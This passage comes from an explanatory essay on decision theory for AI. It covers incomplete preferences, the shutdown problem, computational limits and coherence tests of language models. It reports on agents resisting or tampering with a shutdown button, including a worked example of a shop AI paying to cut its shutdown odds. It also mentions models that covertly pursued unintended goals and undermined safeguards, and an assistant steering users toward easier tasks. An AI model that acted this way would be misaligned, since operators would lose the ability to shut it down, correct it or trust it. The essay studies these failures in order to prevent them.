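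They also listed problems with the argument, the main one being that John and David plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Thornley centred a reply on this problem. If John and David looked ahead while trading, they could follow the Caprice Rule and accept anchovy in order to reach pepperoni, so they would not need a contract. If they never looked ahead, they would not notice what they were missing and would have no reason to change.

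In the remaining case, a far-sighted designer or training process sets the preferences of a short-sighted agent. Thornley conceded that completing those preferences can help, but only if some situations are more common than others. Suppose that picking A means missing an improved A half the time, and picking B means missing an improved B half the time. An agent that picks A with probability p then misses out with probability ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½, whatever p is. Real environments are rarely so balanced, so I expect ordinary training to close some gaps in the agent's preferences unless developers deliberately train to keep them.

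Another worry is that Thornley's policy closes the gaps in an agent's preferences by itself. An agent that trades the egg and dollar for the album and then refuses the egg alone behaves as if it preferred the album to the egg. After enough choices, it might behave as if all its preferences were complete. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, calls this trammelling. He proves that an agent with gaps can avoid sure losses, even under uncertainty, by applying a rule much like Thornley's to whole plans. He then argues that trammelling does not occur when the agent can foresee its possible choices. His example is a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but it chose its direction arbitrarily.

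Past choices can restrict the agent when options turn up that it had not foreseen, but Petersen proved that this restriction has a limit. Suppose the options fall into groups, and the agent can compare any two options within a group but none across groups. Then it can still choose arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are groups. If every offer is either the egg or the album, plus some amount of cash, the best egg offer and the best album offer both stay open, however many choices the agent has made.

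Wentworth replied that this was the wrong thing to prove. A mule halfway to the hay behaves like a mule that prefers hay. Similarly, an AI might arbitrarily pick a plan in which nobody shuts it down, and from then on defend that plan against its operators. Petersen answered that Thornley's shutdown proposal has further conditions to prevent this, but he had not yet worked out formally how they combine with his rule.

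Wentworth and Lorell returned to the subject in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), which does not rely on a trader. They consider an agent that cares only about the final state of the world and knows the result of every action. Suppose it can walk to any room in a house but always stays where it is. If staying is always optimal, all the rooms must be equally good. The agent's behaviour therefore fits only trivial values, on which nothing matters. This assumption about what the agent cares about also rules out Shah's construction, which relied on utilities over whole histories.

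The theorem does show that gaps in an agent's preferences affect its behaviour. Suppose an agent keeps whichever it has of the egg and the album, with or without the dollar. Those choices fit only values that rank all these outcomes equally. But the agent also takes a free dollar whenever it can, which those values give it no reason to do. So the theorem describes this agent poorly, and does not show that the agent loses anything it wants.

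### Agents that do not resist shutdown

Thornley's interest in gaps comes from the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out a theorem of Thornley's about why this is hard. Suppose an agent can influence the button, reasons by backward induction, doesn't mind interfering with the button as such, and meets a few other conditions. It will try to prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects when the button stays unpressed, and will try to press the button if it prefers what it expects after a press.

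An agent with complete preferences can avoid preferring either earlier or later shutdown only by being exactly indifferent between them, and a slight improvement to either option would then create a preference. A preferential gap is a lack of preference that can survive such improvements. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens before shutdown. An AI that runs a shop would prefer a profitable month before shutdown to an unprofitable one, but would have no preference between any month and any week.

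In practice, an agent near a shutdown button chooses between gambles, and philosophers disagree about how gaps between outcomes carry over to gambles. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes gets the egg and which gets the album, then adds a dollar to the left box. However the coin landed, the agent has no preference between the contents of the two boxes, which suggests that it may take either. But the left box offers the same chances of egg and album as the right, plus a dollar. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that the agent should prefer the left box. If they are right, an agent can have gaps between outcomes and still have firm preferences between gambles.

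Thornley proves that an agent with preferences only between trajectories of the same length will, given some other conditions, follow a rule called Neutrality+. Such an agent maximizes expected utility but ignores how likely each length is. Suppose the shop AI has even odds of running for a week, with a profit of $10,000, or a month, with a profit of $40,000. For $1,000, it can tamper with the button and cut the chance of an early shutdown to 1%. An ordinary profit-maximizer would pay, because its expected profit would rise from $25,000 to 0.99 × $39,000 + 0.01 × $9,000 = $38,700. An AI following Neutrality+ compares profits separately for each length. Tampering would leave it $1,000 poorer whether it ran for a week or a month, so it doesn't tamper.

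*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences, but starts from a game in which an AI tries to satisfy a human's preferences. Each act combines a yes-or-no shutdown instruction with an ordinary action. Among other conditions, the paper says that preferences about shutdown and preferences about ordinary actions should not depend on each other.

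Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested Thornley's idea in 2026 by training agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, where pressing a button makes the game longer. According to Thorstad, they scored each agent on neutrality, which is highest when the agent chooses every available game length equally often, and on usefulness, the share of the available coins it collects given the length it chose. The agents came close to the maximum on both.

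Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness hides a loss. If a short game yields one coin and a long game yields two, a neutral agent averages 1.5 coins, while an ordinary agent always plays the long game and gets two. The gap grows without limit as the long game's payoff rises. Cullen and colleagues acknowledged that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. The loss is hard to avoid, since an agent that won't act to prolong its own operation must sometimes give up what it could have done with the extra time.

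Thorstad also doubts that the sacrifice is necessary. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI might prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The request would be evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and an AI that respected people's wishes would have a further reason to obey. This works if the AI cares enough about what people want, but Thornley's proposal is meant for an AI that may not.

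## Computational limits and evidence from AI models

Simon's main reason for thinking that nobody could meet the Olympian standard was the size of the problems, and computers have become enormously faster since he gave it in 1955. Whether more computing power closes the gap depends on which limit is in the way. Simon ranked the limits in a letter of 25 May 2000 to the economist K. Vela Velupillai, whose book *Computable Economics* he had been reading. The letter, which Velupillai quotes at length, describes four boundaries, each stricter than the one before:

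1. Computability. Some problems have no general method of solution, however much time and memory a computer has. For example, no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.
2. Worst-case complexity. Other problems have a method, but on the hardest cases the time it needs grows so fast that large cases are out of reach.
3. Average-case complexity. This concerns typical cases instead of the hardest ones. Simon thought it came closer to real life but knew of few results.
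4. Practice. This is what people actually manage, with and without their computers.

Simon added that people spend most of their lives making decisions too complex for them to handle exactly, and that they get by with satisficing and similar methods.

A faster computer moves only the fourth boundary. The other three are mathematical facts, although people may discover that they had drawn one in the wrong place. Suppose the house seller is considering 60 possible repairs and wants the best combination. There are 2⁶⁰ combinations, and a computer that checks a million a second would need about 36,500 years. A computer a thousand times faster would need about 36 years. But unless she finds a better method than checking every combination, each thousandfold increase in speed lets her consider only ten more repairs in the same time.

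### Is satisficing the general case?

Economists often model a boundedly rational agent as an Olympian one with something taken away, such as part of its memory. Velupillai argues that this is backwards, because satisficing is the general case and Olympian choice is a special and uninteresting one.

Velupillai's analogy comes from linear programming, which means maximizing a total subject to limits such as a budget. Computers solve these problems quickly when the quantities can be fractions, but no quick general method is known for when they must be whole numbers. Suppose the seller of a house has $10,000 for repairs. Mending the roof costs $6,000 and adds $9,000 to the price of the house, while new windows and a new kitchen cost $5,000 each and add $7,000 each. If she could buy fractions of a repair, she would mend the roof, which returns the most per dollar, and spend the other $4,000 on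 four-fifths of the windows. If she has to buy whole repairs, dropping the windows from this plan leaves her with only the roof and a gain of $9,000, when the windows and kitchen together would have gained her $14,000. The whole-number problem needs a different method, and Velupillai thinks bounded choice does too.

Velupillai makes this precise with the satisfiability problem. A formula contains true-or-false variables grouped into clauses, and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of values makes at least one entry in every clause true. He reads this as satisficing, since each clause is a standard that the solution must meet. If true counts as 1 and false as 0, the clause "x₁ or not x₂" becomes the inequality x₁ + (1 − x₂) ≥ 1. To turn this into an optimization problem, he replaces the 1 on the right of one inequality with y and looks for the largest possible y. The formula is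 satisfiable exactly when this maximum is at least 1.

This translation also works in reverse, which weakens the claim that one case is more general. Suppose someone can always say correctly whether any plan would bring the seller at least a given price. If the best price is one of 32,768 whole-dollar amounts, they can find it by answering fifteen such questions, because each answer halves the range and 2¹⁵ = 32,768. Answering such questions perfectly is therefore about as hard as maximizing.

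Velupillai's formal satisficer must give the right answer in every case, including those where no option is good enough. Simon's seller has an easier task, because she lowers her price when the search goes badly and never has to establish that nobody would have paid $18,000. Velupillai's mathematics therefore describes something more demanding than what Simon meant by satisficing. His criticism of the economists is stronger. The Olympian model doesn't explain how the agent calculates, so taking away some of the agent's memory does not produce a theory of how a limited agent chooses.

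### What changed in October 2026

Satisfiability is also where Simon's second boundary has moved. Computer scientists call a problem easy, or "in P", if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution is easy to check. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. A problem is NP-hard if an easy method for it would give easy methods for everything in NP. The standard example is 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability with three entries per clause.

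Most researchers assumed that 3-SAT was hard in a stronger sense as well. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, every method for solving 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps, where n is the number of variables and c is some fixed number above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm, with a computer-checked proof, that refutes it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the main term in its running time as

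2^(O(n × log log n ÷ √log n))

The O notation omits a constant factor. The exponent still grows with n, but it eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, and the hypothesis rules out such an exponent.

Any eventual saving would appear only on enormous inputs. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, then at 65,536 variables the fraction log log n ÷ √log n would be 4 ÷ 4 = 1, so there would be no saving over trying every assignment. The exponent would fall to half of n only at 2²⁵⁶ variables, a number with 78 digits. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own settings that the real algorithm remains an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

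The result also does not carry over to every problem in NP. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest tour of a set of cities. Translating that problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the saving disappears. P versus NP also remains open. When OpenAI released hundreds of other mathematical results earlier in October, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that none of them brought an answer closer.

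One of those results, the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture by OpenAI's model, strengthened the case for limits. When an agent can't find the best option, the conjecture restricts how close it can be guaranteed to get. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz states it in terms of equations that each fix the difference between two unknowns, like a requirement that two clocks be a certain number of hours apart. Even when some setting of the clocks satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies 1% is NP-hard if the dials have enough hours.

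According to Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, this implies that for a series of optimization problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is NP-hard. One of them is Max Cut, which is like dividing wedding guests between two tables to separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible. Tossing a coin for each guest separates half the pairs on average. The standard method guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible number, and unless P equals NP, no efficient method can guarantee more. So an aspiration level can also be too high for any efficient search to guarantee meeting it.

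These are all worst-case results, which apply to methods that must work on every input, including the hardest. An actual wedding may be easy to seat. Practical programs for satisfiability guess a value, follow its consequences, and record the reason for any contradiction so they don't repeat it, and they often succeed on large formulas. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat these programs. He also writes that, apart from breaking codes, we are running out of real-world problems that still need P to equal NP.

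Complexity theory therefore allows for an AI that chooses almost perfectly in nearly every situation it meets. But if P does not equal NP, no efficient agent can be guaranteed to choose perfectly in all of them, and Simon's definition requires that guarantee. Even if P equals NP, an agent could not meet the definition, because it would still lack some of the inputs, as the playground managers in Milwaukee did.

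### The best program for the machine

An agent meets the standard of bounded optimality if it runs the best program possible for its machine and environment. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, contrasts this standard with satisficing because bounded optimality keeps the ideal of optimizing but applies it to the program, within the limits of the agent's own architecture.

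Suppose a chess computer can examine a million positions before each move. With about 30 legal moves in a position, one program could search every line four moves deep, counting both players' moves, since 30⁴ = 810,000. Another could consider only the three most promising moves each time and search twelve deep, since 3¹² = 531,441. The second program searches deeper but sometimes discards the best move immediately. Which program wins more games depends on how well the second one selects promising moves and on the opponents. The boundedly optimal program is the one that scores best against those opponents, out of all the programs that could run on this computer. It will still lose to a perfect player, and it will make moves that it would have rejected with more time.

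This standard also avoids the regress that troubled Simon's critics, in which an agent must calculate how long to calculate. The chess program only needs a good rule for when to stop searching, and its designers may have found that rule by trial and error. The program itself does not have to calculate whether a deeper search is worth the time.

An AI could approach bounded optimality without becoming Olympian. Developers already compare programs on the same hardware and keep the better ones, and training does something similar automatically. Neither process requires the program to list every option or assign a probability to every outcome. But it may be impossible to tell how close a program has come to bounded optimality, because proving that no better program exists can be far harder than playing chess.

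How much extra computing power helps depends on the program. Hyland and colleagues compare a chess engine with an agent that stores positions it has met and the move that worked best in each. Extra time lets the engine search deeper but doesn't help the other agent, which only looks up its move and needs more memory and more games to improve. They also point out that an agent can be effectively unbounded on a small set of goals, as a calculator is on the sums it supports. An AI can therefore reach the ideal on one task while remaining far from it on another.

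More calculation can even make a choice worse. Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, gives three reasons why using a simple rule of thumb may be rational. The effort it saves may outweigh the accuracy it loses, the fuller procedure may be beyond the agent's abilities, or the simple rule may be more accurate. The simple rule can be more accurate when the fuller procedure overfits. If the seller has seen only five sales in her street, she can devise a formula with enough terms to match all five prices exactly, but it will reflect chance features of those sales as well as what made the houses valuable. The average of the five prices may predict her own price better.

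Thorstad also argues that people have some inconsistent beliefs because they reason as well as their limits allow, and that avoiding these inconsistencies would waste effort. If the same is true of machines, the best program for a given computer might have a few circular preferences because removing them would use more resources than they waste. Omohundro allowed for this exception.

### Expected utility as a standard for AI

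Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that expected-utility theory is a poor standard for designing or analysing AI. They accept Thornley's argument that an agent can avoid sure losses without complete preferences, and Shah's that we can infer little about an agent's behaviour from the fact that it can be represented as a maximizer. They also make an argument about computation.

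Modibo Camara showed in 2022 that agents with some simple kinds of utility function can make choices that satisfy the axioms in a reasonable time, but agents with a large class of other utility functions can't. Those agents must either break the axioms to approximately maximize their utility function, or obey the axioms and give up maximizing it even approximately. For example, a shopper who values each item separately can decide on one item at a time, but one who wants the lamp only with the desk, and the desk only without the sofa, has to compare whole combinations.

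This objection is stronger than the observation that maximizing is slow. According to the coherence argument, violations of the axioms are faults that a capable agent will correct, but here correcting them may leave the agent with less of what it values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the objection would no longer hold if someone proved that P equals NP, or if AI systems had resources vast enough to solve all the relevant problems anyway. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not prove that P equals NP or give AI systems those resources.

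Computational intractability is an objection only to exact maximization. An agent that pursues a goal approximately can be as worrying as one that pursues it perfectly. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, could work out with very little computation that it should resist being turned off.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have AI systems that work like tools, with consistent preferences inside each task and none about which task comes next. They show that the obvious design fails. Suppose an assistant receives a reward R(s, c) that depends on the state of the world, s, and on its current instruction, c, and that it maximizes the total over time:

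U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T)

An AI assistant that earns one point for translating a novel and one point for adding up a bill will collect far more points from a user who only has bills, so it has a reason to steer its user away from novels. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a remedy that extends Thornley's idea for shutdown. The assistant would have complete preferences between histories in which it receives the same instructions at the same times, and preferential gaps between all others. It would try to translate the novel well but would have no preference for being asked to add up a bill instead. They concede that nobody yet knows how to build this into AI systems at scale.

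They also wrote in 2024 that most existing AI systems were already tools, because they compute for a limited time and have no representation of their own existence in the world. This description fits a route planner much better than it fits current language models. Hyland and colleagues cite experiments in which advanced models covertly pursued goals their developers had not intended and undermined safeguards. A model that can do this has some representation of its own situation, so its developers can't assume it is a tool by default.

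### Tests of language models

Whether models become more coherent as they grow is partly a matter for experiment. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked language models which of two described outcomes they preferred. They then fitted each outcome with an average utility, μ, and a spread, σ, to allow for answers that varied. On this model, the chance of choosing x over y is

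P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. If x's average is one unit higher and the square root also comes to one unit, the language model should choose x about 84% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models fitted this pattern better and had fewer circular preferences. The utilities they assigned to lotteries also came closer to the weighted average that the theory requires.

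These results support the prediction that models become more coherent as they become more capable, but the method can't settle the dispute over completeness. If a model splits its answers evenly between two outcomes, the fitted curve assigns them equal utility, though the model may instead have a preferential gap. Distinguishing the two would require improving one outcome slightly and checking whether the split changes. A model's answers about imaginary outcomes may also differ from what it does when it has a task to finish.

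*The Hot Mess of AI*, which researchers working with Anthropic published in 2026, points the other way. They gave models the same problems many times and divided the error into bias, which is the same in every run, and variance, which differs from run to run. Their measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

Errors became less coherent in this sense as models reasoned for longer. On hard problems, larger models were not reliably more coherent than smaller ones. The researchers inferred that failures of advanced AI might look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

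The measure's main weakness is that it expresses variance as a share of total error. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, so its incoherence is 0.10 ÷ 0.40 = 25%. A larger model has 0.05 of each, so its incoherence is 50%. By this measure the larger model is twice as incoherent, although its answers vary half as much and its total error is a quarter as large. Inconsistency also does not guarantee safety. A large company may waste more effort on internal disputes than a corner shop and still drive the shop out of business.

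The two papers are compatible because they use "coherence" to mean different things. Mazeika and colleagues measured whether a model's choices fit a single ranking of outcomes, while the Anthropic paper measured whether a model repeats the same mistakes. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a sum every time has no variance on it, whatever its preferences. Another model could rank outcomes consistently and still make a different mistake each time it tries to debug a long program.

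Neither paper tested for Olympian rationality. Mazeika and colleagues came closest to testing Simon's first requirement, a well-defined utility function, but they supplied the options, so the models never had to come up with their own, such as holding an auction. The other paper measured variation between runs, which can be done without knowing whether a model has a utility function. A test of the third requirement would check whether a model's probabilities for combinations of events are consistent. For example, a model should never rate a rise in interest rates and a fall in house prices as more likely together than the rise alone. Developers have since replaced the models in both papers with more capable ones, so the trends the papers found are better evidence about current models than the scores are.
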